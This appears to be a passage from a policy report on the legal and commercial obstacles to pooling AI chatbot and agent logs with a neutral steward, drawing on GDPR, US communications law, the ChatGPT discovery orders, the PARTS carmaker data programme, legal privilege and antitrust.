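Explicit consent is one exception that permits the use of sensitive data, but users who agree may differ from those who refuse, and a woman who describes her sister's illness cannot consent for her sister. The exceptions for research and public health depend on EU or national law, so what they permit could vary between countries. Filtering out sensitive conversations would defeat the purpose of a study of medical advice. It would be unreliable for any other study because people mention illnesses while asking for help with unrelated tasks, such as a spreadsheet. If the company does not separate the sensitive conversations from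 the rest, the Court of Justice treats the whole dataset as sensitive.

Anonymising the records first does not avoid the problem, because the EDPB regards anonymisation as a use of personal data that needs its own legal ground and, for health details, its own exception. The EDPB presumes that the original ground and exception carry over if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purpose. A developer could reasonably claim this for safety checks on its own product, but the claim is weaker when the main beneficiaries are other companies' users.

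The Council's position on the Digital Omnibus would let companies use some sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards. A steward would study failures rather than train models, so the change might not cover it.

### Notice and transfer abroad

The Court held that the Single Resolution Board had to tell people who would receive their comments, or at least what kind of recipient would. It reasoned that people need this information when they decide whether to provide their data, and at that moment the data were personal for the Board. The Court therefore rejected the Board's argument that it did not need to mention Deloitte if the comments were anonymous in Deloitte's hands.

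The ruling makes old logs difficult to pool if the developer did not tell users about a steward before they typed. Such a developer would do better to change its notice first and contribute only later conversations. The wording also matters, because the EDPB says companies should not call data "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

Sending personal data to the United States also needs a legal basis. American companies can join the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which permits such transfers, but only if the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation has jurisdiction over them. Most non-profits fall outside that jurisdiction, so a steward like MITRE would probably have to sign the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, and the developer would have to assess whether American surveillance law undermined them. *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border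 transfers* (2025), by the law firm Kennedys, suggests that these rules may not apply if the recipient cannot re-identify anyone. That could help with event records in fixed fields but would not help with the fire chief's conversation.

### The Stored Communications Act

For American users, the Stored Communications Act restricts two kinds of service offered to the public. Electronic communication services, such as email, let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services store or process data for their customers. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2702* bars both from knowingly disclosing the contents of communications to any person or entity, with exceptions such as the user's consent. The ban covers contents regardless of who wrote them, so deleting names from the logs may not make sharing them lawful.

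*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that chatbots fall under the Act. For more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. A federal agent's application for a warrant against OpenAI also cited the Act, which suggests that the federal government agrees, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template. A panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought that many chatbots are probably services of both kinds. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* concludes that the Act likely protects AI providers from civil subpoenas for the content of their subscribers' chats.

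The opposing argument is that chatbot conversations may fall outside the Act's definitions. The Act protects data that a remote computing service holds solely to store or process, if the provider has no authority to read the data for other services. Many chatbot terms let the developer use conversations to improve its models. A developer could also argue that it is the recipient of the user's message, like a shop that receives an order, and recipients can consent to disclosure.

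A federal court accepted a related argument in 2005, after the airline JetBlue gave passenger records to a contractor for a security study. The court dismissed the claim under the Act because JetBlue sold flights and did not provide a communication or computing service. That argument is harder to make for a chatbot, because processing the user's text is the service the customer pays for. A cautious developer would assume that the Act applies and ask for consent.

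### Other American rules

State wiretap laws mostly concern interception. California's requires consent from everyone in a conversation before an outsider reads a message in transit, and people have used it to sue companies whose websites pass chat messages to a vendor. It allows damages of $5,000 per violation. If a court counted each conversation separately, damages for 100,000 conversations would total $500 million. Sending the steward stored records a day later should be safer than streaming conversations live.

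California's consumer privacy law restricts pooling less than the GDPR does. It exempts de-identified data if the company takes reasonable precautions, publicly promises not to re-identify anyone and binds the recipient by contract. The data must still be impossible to link to a particular person by reasonable means, so the fire chief's conversation would probably not qualify.

The federal health privacy rules (HIPAA) cover hospitals, insurers and their contractors. They generally do not apply when someone at home asks a chatbot about epilepsy. Where they apply, one way to de-identify a record is to remove 18 kinds of identifier. The last kind is any unique number, characteristic or code, which would include a description such as "first woman to run the fire brigade". Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers consumer apps. It requires companies to get consent before sharing health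 data, unless the sharing is needed to provide the service the consumer requested, and it lets consumers sue.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. In 2023 the counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after sharing users' health information with advertisers, despite promising to keep it private. A developer whose policy says it shares conversations only with its suppliers would take a similar risk by sending them to a steward. The commission has little power over most non-profits, so if the steward were one, the commission might be able to punish the developer for a broken promise but not the steward.

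### A private steward and the government

Under the US Stored Communications Act, a provider may give records other than contents to a private body, but generally not to a government agency without legal process. Sending traces without the text might therefore be lawful if the steward is MITRE but not if it is a federal office. Neither may receive the contents of conversations without consent or another exception.

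OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses the contents of user conversations. Prosecutors already use such conversations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, prosecutors in a case over the fires around Los Angeles alleged that the defendant had asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire.

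A private steward could weaken this protection by accident. The steward does not offer a communication service to the public, so the Act may not cover the copies it holds, and the police might be able to get them with a subpoena. The Perkins Coie panel also warned that a court may find that users have less expectation of privacy in a conversation when many organisations have access to it.

Pfefferkorn worries about reverse warrants, in which the police ask a company to identify everyone who typed a certain prompt. With a pool, the police could search several companies' conversations at once, note the codes of the matches, and then serve each company with a warrant for the accounts. If the steward never held the text, the police would have nothing there to search, which is perhaps the best legal argument for leaving conversations on the companies' own machines.

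### Business customers' contracts

A contract may prevent a developer from contributing a conversation even if privacy law would allow it. When a business such as a bank or shop builds an assistant on a developer's model, the business usually decides what happens to the data, and the developer promises to use the data only to provide the service. Under European data protection law, the business is then the controller and the developer is its processor. If the developer sent the conversations to a steward for its own purposes, it would break the contract and take on a controller's legal duties for that use.

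Under HIPAA, a hospital's contractor may de-identify patient records only if its contract allows it. A bank owes its customers confidentiality regardless of the AI developer's terms.

The developer could ask for permission with a standard clause in its contracts, but large customers would probably strike it out at first. Alternatively, the deployer could contribute directly. It already has most of the useful record, such as the complaint about the wrong order, and it can tell its own customers what it plans to do. The steward would then need agreements with hundreds of deployers, whereas a pool of large developers might need six.

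### The ChatGPT logs

American judges have already had to decide how far de-identification protects users. The New York Times and other newspapers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, asked for ChatGPT conversations to see how often the model reproduced their articles. In June 2025, Judge Sidney Stein said that OpenAI must keep preserving its logs despite the company's privacy objections, according to Law360.

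On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). The logs came from consumer accounts, so they did not include business customers' data. The judge noted that OpenAI stored "tens of billions" of logs, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, so the sample would be at most about 0.1% of the total.

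OpenAI objected that the order endangered its users' privacy and was too burdensome. It proposed to search the sample itself and produce only conversations involving the newspapers' work. Wang refused to reconsider in early December. OpenAI had meanwhile taken its objection to Stein (OpenAI, 2025), who upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes the conclusion that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the documents' relevance. OpenAI had to produce the entire sample (National Law Review, 2026). The copyright case was still pending in November 2026.

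Three safeguards persuaded the court. OpenAI removed identifying information, a process Wang called "exhaustive". A protective order restricted what the newspapers could do with the logs, and only their lawyers could see some of the material. A steward could write all three safeguards into its contracts.

Unlike a voluntary pool, a court order gives a company legal authority to disclose logs, and a lawyer who misused them would have to answer to the court. Nobody in the case measured how many of the users a modern language model could identify. The orders are therefore decent evidence that American courts will accept de-identification combined with tight access, but they do little to show that de-identification would work by itself. They also show contributors a risk of pooling, since a litigant might ask the steward for the same logs.

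### Who speaks for the users

In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI argued for the users' privacy, but it also had its own reason to keep the logs from the newspapers. In a negotiation over a pool, its interests might conflict with users' privacy, since it would be one of the contributors.

As employees, pilots had unions to represent them when airlines and the FAA designed the flight-data programmes, and they could refuse to co-operate unless they were protected from punishment. The unions are still involved in the daily work. Under the FAA's guidance, only a "gatekeeper", normally a member of the pilots' association, can link a recording to a crew. If analysts need to know why a crew descended too fast, a colleague whom the crew trusts can phone and ask.

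Chatbot users have no such representative. More than a billion people use AI, and they have no common employer and no way to elect a delegate. A user can switch chatbots, but if the pool works as intended, the new chatbot's developer will also contribute logs. A pilot worries about losing a licence, while a user may worry that a spouse, an insurer or the police will see their conversations.

People who use AI at work are a partial exception, since their unions or works councils could bargain for them. European unions already take an interest in employees' data rights. In November, the German news site netzpolitik.org reported on a European Trade Union Institute study which found that the Digital Omnibus would weaken those rights (Turki, 2026).

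For users without a union, campaign groups are the nearest substitute. The GDPR lets a non-profit bring a complaint on a person's behalf, and noyb specialises in this. But a complaint comes after the decision it challenges. A steward could give consumer and patient groups seats on its board, with a vote on each study that requires people to read conversations. These groups would represent users much more loosely than a union represents pilots, because users don't elect them and they cannot call a strike. The steward could also let users opt out, which would leave gaps in the data but give each person some say.

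### The same transfer with counts only

Suppose the developer keeps the conversations and runs a classifier on its own servers. The developer then tells the steward that the chatbot answered 100,000 questions about medicines that month and gave dangerous advice in 38 cases.

| | De-identified conversations | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in the steward's hands | Very likely | No, if the groups are large enough |
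| Legal ground and health-data exception | Developer and steward both need them | Only the developer needs them, for the counting |
| Notice to users | Names the steward, or its type, as a recipient | Explains that the developer turns conversations into anonymous statistics |
| Transfer to the US | Needs contract clauses or another basis | Unrestricted |
| Stored Communications Act | Requires consent or another exception, if the Act applies | Does not stand in the way, since totals reveal no contents |
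| Business contracts | Usually need the customer's permission | May already allow it as usage data |

The steward's own legal problems mostly disappear, as do those posed by the transfer rules. The remaining problems are the developer's. Running a classifier on conversations about epilepsy uses health data, so the developer still needs a legal ground and an exception to do it. Its argument is stronger here because it can present the counting as part of the safety checks on its own service and rely on the grounds it already has for those checks, though it still has to keep its privacy promises.

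Counts can also be too small to protect privacy, and the European Data Protection Board warns that combining totals may expose a single person. A report of one dangerous answer about epilepsy drugs, in one small country, in one week, might be enough for a relative to recognise the patient. Using wider groups or adding noise to the counts would solve this for the 38 cases but, as usual, would make rare failures harder to detect.

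The counts would still show how often the product gave dangerous advice. The developer may not want its competitors or a plaintiff's lawyer to learn this, and privacy law does not protect the developer from that disclosure.

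## Trade secrets, lawsuits and the reasons to join

A company that can legally contribute telemetry may still have good reasons to refuse. Competitors could learn a lot from its records, and people suing it could use them as evidence. American carmakers have pooled data despite being rivals, but that data reveals much less than AI logs would.

### What a rival could learn

The table lists what a competitor might learn from a month of a developer's records, through a leak or poorly disguised results. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything.

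| What the records reveal | What a rival could do with it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Customer mix | Aim its sales staff at the industries that are growing | Broad industry groups with several contributors in each |
| Usage growth | Estimate revenue before the company publishes it | Results that give rates without volumes, after a delay |
| Failure rates | Quote them to the company's customers | Private benchmarks and no named comparisons |
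| Unreleased abilities | Learn what the next model can do and when to expect it | Event records that omit the model's name and the details of the task |
| System prompts | Copy the instructions that make a product work well | A random code in place of each prompt |
| Model outputs | Train a competing model on them | Text that stays on the developer's servers |

Most of these safeguards limit the analysis. If a random code replaces each system prompt, an analyst can still see that failures cluster in sessions with the same instructions, but has to ask the contributor what the instructions were. Withholding all records of unreleased models would be worse, because the pool could then miss an event like the Hugging Face breach. A reasonable compromise would be to record what happened and identify the model only as "unreleased".

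Averages can also reveal individual companies' results when few companies contribute. Suppose three developers of equal size contribute. One has 10 failures per million tasks and learns that the average for all three is 20, so it knows that the other two average 25. If it can guess one of their rates, it can calculate the other.

Model outputs need stronger protection than the rest of the shared data because they can help a rival build a product, not just learn about one. The rival could train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which developers call distillation. Agent traces could be especially useful for this because they show each step the stronger model took to complete a long task. Removing names does not help, since the rival needs only the answers. A few thousand good examples may be enough to teach a narrow skill, and the stronger model's developer could not easily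 prove afterwards that a rival had used them.

If the steward used one developer's model to classify another's conversations, it could be sending those conversations to a competitor, so it would do better to run the classifier on machines it controls. It might also want to train a failure detector on several companies' outputs. The contracts would have to allow that and forbid training for any other purpose.

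### How carmakers pool their data

The best evidence that rivals outside aviation will pool data comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Carmakers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began exploring a version of ASIAS for cars in 2017. They started PARTS in 2018 as a pilot on automatic emergency braking.

MITRE also holds the carmakers' data. According to MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, the government sees only aggregate results. Each carmaker also receives a private comparison of its own vehicles with the group. In *Senators Peters, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Research*, published by Senator Gary Peters' office, General Motors gave these comparisons as a reason for its support.

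NHTSA's *PARTS* explains that joining is voluntary, that members may leave at any time and that the Department of Transportation currently pays the full cost. Decisions require consensus, and NHTSA has one vote like every other member, so a carmaker can block a study it expects to make it look bad. That veto probably makes joining feel safer, but it may also explain why the main published studies measure how well safety features work and don't identify whose cars do worst.

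The largest study so far is PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, published in January 2025. Nine of the 11 member companies supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles, showing which driver-assistance features each one had when it left the factory. MITRE used vehicle identification numbers to match the lists to police records of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. It found 7.7 million vehicles that had been in a crash, 2.1 million of them in the kinds of crash that the features are meant to prevent. To keep results anonymous, PARTS studied a class of vehicle only if at least three makers had models in it.

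The researchers used the number of times cars were struck from behind, rather than mileage, as a proxy for how much those cars were driven in traffic. Automatic braking can stop a car from running into the one in front, but should make little difference to how often another driver runs into it from behind.

Effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the feature) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without it)

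In an invented example, cars with automatic braking strike another car 500 times and are struck 1,000 times, a ratio of 0.5. Cars without it have 1,000 crashes of each type, a ratio of 1. The effectiveness is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1, or 50%. The real study also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

It found that automatic braking reduced these front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. A version that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by 9%. Systems that steer a car back into its lane had small effects that varied with the speed limit. A follow-up in November, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), used the same vehicle data and found that automatic braking prevented 55% of front-to-rear crashes with moderate or worse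 injuries.

A carmaker can do some of this alone, and General Motors had already studied its own cars with the University of Michigan. The pedestrian result is better evidence for pooling. Pedestrian crashes are much rarer than rear-end collisions, and PARTS had no statistically significant estimate for them until its second study, which had nearly three times as much data as the first.

The estimates have important weaknesses. The researchers knew that a car had a feature but not whether the driver had switched it on. Police reports leave out many minor crashes and often lack details such as the car's actual speed. Too few cars from 2020 onwards lack automatic braking to allow a comparison, so the researchers assumed that an earlier trend had continued.

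An AI pool could borrow the method so that contributors would not have to reveal how many tasks their agents carried out. To test whether a permission check prevents agents from deleting the wrong files, a steward could compare the number of wrong deletions with the number of failures that the check cannot affect, such as arithmetic mistakes in summaries. A suitable comparison would be hard to find, because companies might introduce the check together with a better model that also makes fewer arithmetic mistakes.

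### Why carmakers' data are easier to share

A carmaker gives away little by telling MITRE that a certain car has automatic braking, because dealers advertise the feature and rivals can buy the car. The police wrote the crash records and the states supplied them, so no carmaker had to admit to a failure that outsiders did not know about. Carmakers also contributed results from government safety tests, which they had already submitted to NHTSA.

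The closest thing in a car to an AI log is telematics, the data that the car's sensors collect and transmit. This data could show whether a driver had switched a feature on and what the car did before a crash. MITRE reported in December 2023 that PARTS was exploring the use of telematics, and its 2025 brochure says the partners are still exploring it. In January 2025, MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* promised that future studies would try to determine whether features were on. The November study still lacked that information, but it reused the earlier dataset, so the delay may be due as much to timing as to reluctance.

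PARTS is therefore strong evidence that competitors will let a neutral body combine moderately sensitive records, at least when the government pays, but much weaker evidence that they would hand over detailed logs of their own products going wrong. For an AI pool, the nearest equivalent would be a list of the safeguards each deployment uses, matched to incidents that someone else has recorded. That modest start could show, for example, whether agents that need human approval for large payments cause fewer losses.

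The U.S. Senate's *Vehicle Safety Research Act of 2025* (2025) would give PARTS a basis in law. Companies would keep ownership and control of the data they submit. The bill would also ban attempts to identify participants from the results, exempt the records from public disclosure, and authorise $34 million over five years. Its sponsors say that current law limits the amount and type of data PARTS can handle. The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced in April 2025, and Congress Docket's *Vehicle Safety Research Act of 2025* (2025) lists no action since. It will expire when the present Congress ends in January unless it passes first. The bill has no provision to stop someone who sues a carmaker from asking for the data.

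### Records as evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery, and can subpoena documents from outsiders. A confidentiality clause in the steward's contract would not override a subpoena, though a judge can restrict who sees the material.

AI companies' logs are already open to discovery, as OpenAI learned in the newspapers' copyright case. A pool would also create evidence of how each company compares with its rivals. Say the developer with 38 dangerous answers about medicines in 100,000 learns from the steward in October that the other contributors average 9, and in December a patient follows bad advice, ends up in hospital and sues. The October benchmark would be some of the patient's best evidence, because it would show that the developer knew two months before the injury that its product did worse than its rivals'.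 Without the pool, the patient's lawyers would have to find the failures in the logs themselves, and would have no rivals' rates to compare them with.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, thinks this fear is a main reason companies do not share incidents. He founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies would contribute their own cases, but after eight years they have not done so on the scale he wanted. The legal risk has also grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

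McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could help a single company, but it may make pooling harder. American law generally protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but a company usually loses that protection if it shares them with an outsider such as the steward.

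Taking part could also help a company in court. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argued this about incident reporting in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). A company accused of negligence has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of monitoring failures and fixing them is good evidence. The argument is persuasive for a developer that corrected its medical advice in November, but weaker for one that was still working on a fix in December, or for the roughly half of contributors who fall below the median on any benchmark.

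### Existing legal protections

Aviation's legal protections for shared safety data don't cover AI telemetry, and they are limited even for airlines. Congress has barred the FAA from releasing voluntary safety records, such as crews' reports and flight-recorder data, under freedom-of-information law. FAA rules also bar the agency from using an approved programme's flight-recorder data to punish an airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. These rules restrict the regulator, and courts have disagreed about whether crews' reports are also protected in private lawsuits. In 1997 a federal court in Florida accepted a limited privilege for American Airlines' crew reports after a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise such a privilege after a Comair crash at Lexington.

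Health care has the strongest protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can report errors to a patient safety organisation, a federally listed body that analyses reports from many hospitals. The reports and analyses are privileged, so with narrow exceptions nobody can obtain them by subpoena or use them in court. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy, so an injured patient can still use the record to prove what happened but cannot use the hospital's privileged discussion of why it happened.

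This would be a good model for an AI pool. It would protect the steward's comparisons from discovery but leave the original logs open to it. The Act may already cover a small part of the field. If an AI agent deletes a patient's appointments and the hospital reports the error to its patient safety organisation, the report should be protected. The model developer's own analysis would not be, because the developer is not a health-care provider. Mandatory reporting could also weaken the protection, since Florida's Supreme Court held in 2017 that the Act did not shield incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep.

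The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to covering AI telemetry. It protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", which are information about an attack or a weakness attackers could use. Companies may share these with one another for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law", according to the text on GovInfo. For genuine indicators, this wording should override the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosing messages. *Protection from liability* (U.S. Code, 2024) bars lawsuits over the sharing itself, and the Act also protects sharing from antitrust claims.

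A prompt that tricks an agent into revealing a password would probably count as an indicator, but an agent cancelling the wrong order would not, because nobody attacked it. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need. He told Roll Call that he would still like Congress to add distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Even for indicators, the law protects only the act of sharing, so a customer who loses money because of poor security can still sue over the loss.

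The law's future is uncertain. Its long-term authority ran out in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it limits government pressure over online speech.

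### The dispute over a safe harbour

Some people want Congress to create a safe harbour for AI companies, a legal rule that would shield them from specified penalties or claims if they met set conditions. The term can refer to three different kinds of protection:

- Under a penalty waiver, a regulator agrees not to fine a company for what its contributed records reveal.
- Under a privilege, the steward's analyses stay out of court, but the company's own logs do not.
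- Under immunity, injured people cannot sue a contributor over the harm itself.

Supporters argue that companies will not be candid without protection. McGregor points out that people in aviation report failures because they know the system exists to stop them from happening again. SAFE, a proposed scheme for reporting incidents with AI agents, has no such protection, and TinyFish wrote in a newsletter that it expects companies to be less candid as a result.

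Critics reply that a safe harbour would excuse negligence, and that aviation is a poor precedent because its immunity protects individuals rather than companies. A pilot who reports a mistake through ASAP avoids punishment for it, but if the mistake leads to a crash, the passengers' families can still sue the airline. A careless pilot also risks a career for no extra pay, whereas a developer may profit from releasing a product early and can insure itself against lawsuits. The critics are right that pilots' protection does not justify immunity for companies. But companies decide what to log and which detectors to run, so a pool needs candour from them as well as from their employees.

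The evidence is mixed on whether companies need legal protection before they will share data. When the cybersecurity law's long-term authority ran out, Daniel did not see "too much change" in how much companies shared, although he thought the uncertainty might have deterred newcomers. Carmakers joined PARTS without a privilege against discovery, but their data would seldom embarrass them in court. An AI pool would consist entirely of newcomers with embarrassing data, so these examples may understate its need for protection.

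Privileging the steward's analyses without granting immunity looks like the best compromise. The patient in the medicines example could still obtain the chatbot's logs and question its developer's staff, but would lose the October benchmark, a real loss in a case about what the developer knew. Congress could limit that loss by ending the privilege if a company received a warning of serious danger and did nothing for, say, 60 days. But someone would have to decide what counts as a serious danger and an adequate response, and companies might press the steward to word its warnings mildly.

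McGregor recommends that governments start by collecting AI security incidents, because security reporting is already familiar and politically easier. A pool could start there too, with some help from the 2015 law. But a pool limited to security incidents would add less, because members of the Frontier Model Forum already exchange information about attacks, and it would miss ordinary failures such as wrong orders and bad medical advice.

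### Who would join

Suppose five companies could join a pool. Each contributor's data are worth $2 million a year to every company that can use the findings, including the contributor itself. Joining costs $3 million a year in engineering, legal work and staff time. The table shows one company's net gain, in millions of dollars.

| Other companies in the pool | Join | Stay out, if findings are public | Stay out, if only contributors get findings |
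|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 |

If the findings are public, a company is $1 million better off staying out, whatever the others do. Economists call this the free-rider problem. If all five companies reason this way, none joins and each gains nothing, although each would have gained $7 million if all had joined.

If only contributors get the findings, joining is worthwhile once one other company has joined. The hard part is getting the first two companies to commit together, and a convener such as NHTSA can help with that.

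A company with an unusually bad safety record has another reason to stay out. Suppose it expects joining to cost it $9 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Even if all the others were in the pool and only contributors got the findings, it would lose $2 million by joining. It may also have the most to learn, and it would break even if the findings were worth $2 million more to it than to the others. A privilege that cut the expected cost to $4 million would bring it in. Legal protection therefore does most to attract the companies with the worst records, which is the best argument for it and also the critics' main complaint.

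If the least safe company stayed out, the pool's average failure rate would be too low. Suppose five companies' agents carry out equal numbers of tasks and have 10, 12, 15, 20 and 60 failures per million. The true average is 23.4, but without the last company it is 14.3, about 40% too low. The company with 20 failures per million is better than the true average but looks 40% worse than the pool's. If that persuades it to leave, the pool's average falls to 12.3 and the company with 15 becomes the worst in the pool.

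PARTS has a gap of this kind. The nine companies in its January 2025 study had more than 80% of the US market, but its 11 members do not include Tesla, Volkswagen, BMW or Mercedes-Benz. Nothing in the studies suggests that their cars are less safe, and they may have stayed out for other reasons. Still, the 49% reduction may not hold for Tesla's braking system, because the study had no data on it.

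The bias matters less when a steward is looking for new hazards. A faulty tool that misleads the agents of four companies is worth fixing even if a fifth company hasn't joined. A steward could also learn something about a developer that hasn't joined if banks and shops that use its models contribute their own records.

### Ways to bring in the others

A subsidy deals with free riding most directly. If a government paid half of the $3 million, each company in the example would gain $0.5 million more by joining than by staying out, even if the findings were public. PARTS goes further by charging carmakers nothing, though they still supply staff time. A subsidy would do little to persuade a company worried about a $9 million lawsuit.

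Restricting findings to contributors requires no public money, but it keeps safety information from other companies that could use it. A small clinic should not have to join a pool to learn that its scheduling agent may delete appointments. The steward could send warnings of serious hazards to everyone and reserve benchmarks and detailed analyses for contributors. Benchmarks are well suited to this restriction because a company that supplies no data has nothing to compare with them.

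Insurers could offer lower premiums to companies that contribute logs and pass checks on data quality, such as the steward's test set of known failures. Basing premiums on a company's failure rate would be riskier, because the company would save money by using a detector that misses failures.

Large customers could make contributing logs a condition of purchase. If a government department or hospital chain bought only from contributors, even a developer with a bad record might join to win the contract. This would have less effect on developers that sell mainly to consumers, and almost none on those that give away open-weight models.

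Responsible companies have another reason to join. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that, without good safety statistics, the public will blame every company for the harm that the least responsible one causes. An anonymous pool only partly solves this problem, because it cannot show customers which companies are safe. Contributors might want permission to publish their own results, but if some did, people could draw conclusions about those that didn't, and the pool would lose some of the anonymity that made it safe to join.

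A legal duty would reach every company within the government's jurisdiction, including the least safe. It would also turn a voluntary pool into something closer to mandatory reporting, under which companies usually supply little more than the law requires. A regulator would struggle to tell whether a company had searched its logs thoroughly. Jeanmarie's proposal for incident reports separates incidents by severity. It would require companies to report events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and keep reports of near misses and operational failures voluntary. For a pool, lawmakers could also require companies to report how many tasks their agents carry out, which auditors can check against billing records. The steward would then at least know how much of the industry's use was missing from its figures.

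## Antitrust law

American antitrust law would probably allow a pool that gives its contributors delayed failure totals. It would be far riskier if the pool sent each developer monthly figures on how much business its rivals were doing. No statute draws a line between the two, and the government has withdrawn the guidance that came closest to drawing one.

### How courts judge an exchange of information

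Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts apply the ban in two ways. They treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal outright, or "per se". They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

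Courts normally judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, unless the companies use it to carry out something like a price-fixing agreement. In 1921 the Supreme Court ruled against an exchange in which hardwood producers reported their individual sales in detail and received advice to hold back production. But in 1925 it allowed makers of maple flooring to circulate average costs and summaries of past sales, which they also made public.

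A later case, *Todd v. Exxon*, resembles a log pool more closely because the companies used an intermediary. Oil companies had allegedly exchanged salary data through a consultant, and an employee sued, arguing that the exchange kept pay down. In 2001 a federal appeals court revived the lawsuit. The court considered how current and specific the data were, whether employees could see them too, and whether the market's structure made coordination easy.

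To see why these features matter, suppose two developers, A and B, charge similar prices, and A secretly offers a bank a discount. If both receive monthly usage figures by company name, B sees A's volume jump and offers the same discount to its own customers. A knows this will happen, so it has less reason to offer the discount. The bank then pays more, even though the developers never agreed on a price. If the figures were a year old or combined many companies, B would not notice the jump in time to respond. The problem is worse in a concentrated market because a company can watch three rivals more easily than thirty.

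Sharing failure rates could have a similar effect on safety, because a developer that learns it fails less often than its rivals may spend less on testing. Sharing would also give developers with higher failure rates a reason to improve, and courts would have to weigh the two effects against each other.

### The missing guidance

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share the enforcement of federal antitrust law. Their 1996 guidance for health care included a "safety zone" for hospitals and doctors who exchanged prices or wages. The agencies would normally leave a survey alone if it met four conditions:

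- A third party ran it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- Each published figure drew on at least five providers, and none of them accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Nobody could work out a single provider's figures from the results.

Lawyers in other industries came to rely on the same numbers. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. A department official argued that software can now extract commercially valuable information even from old data.

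The agencies also issued general guidelines for collaborations among competitors in 2000. The guidelines' main safety zone covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, so a pool of the largest AI developers would not have qualified. The guidelines were still useful because they explained how the agencies would analyse collaborations outside the safety zone. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

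In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC gave "information and data sharing" as one example of a possible subject. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

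A steward can follow the old health-care conditions, and probably should, but they no longer guarantee anything.

### Agri Stats and RealPage

In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected data from competing meat processors and sold them reports on prices, costs and output for chicken, pork and turkey. According to the complaint, participating processors accounted for more than 90% of American chicken and turkey sales and 80% of pork sales. The reports left out the processors' names, but the department alleged that readers could often work out whose figures they were seeing. It also alleged that Agri Stats encouraged processors to raise prices and cut supply.

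These were allegations, but the legal theory behind them should worry anyone designing a pool. The government considered the exchange illegal even though Agri Stats was a third party and its reports were nominally anonymous. The department also objected that Agri Stats kept its reports from meat buyers, workers and consumers. An AI pool could face the same complaint if it shared its findings only with contributors to discourage free riders, so publishing the main results would reduce the antitrust risk.

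A pool of AI deployment logs would contain different information from what meat processors exchanged through Agri Stats. A rival could learn much less about pricing from a count of agents that cancelled the wrong order than from a weekly report on the cost of chicken. Usage volumes are closer to what the processors exchanged, since they measure output.

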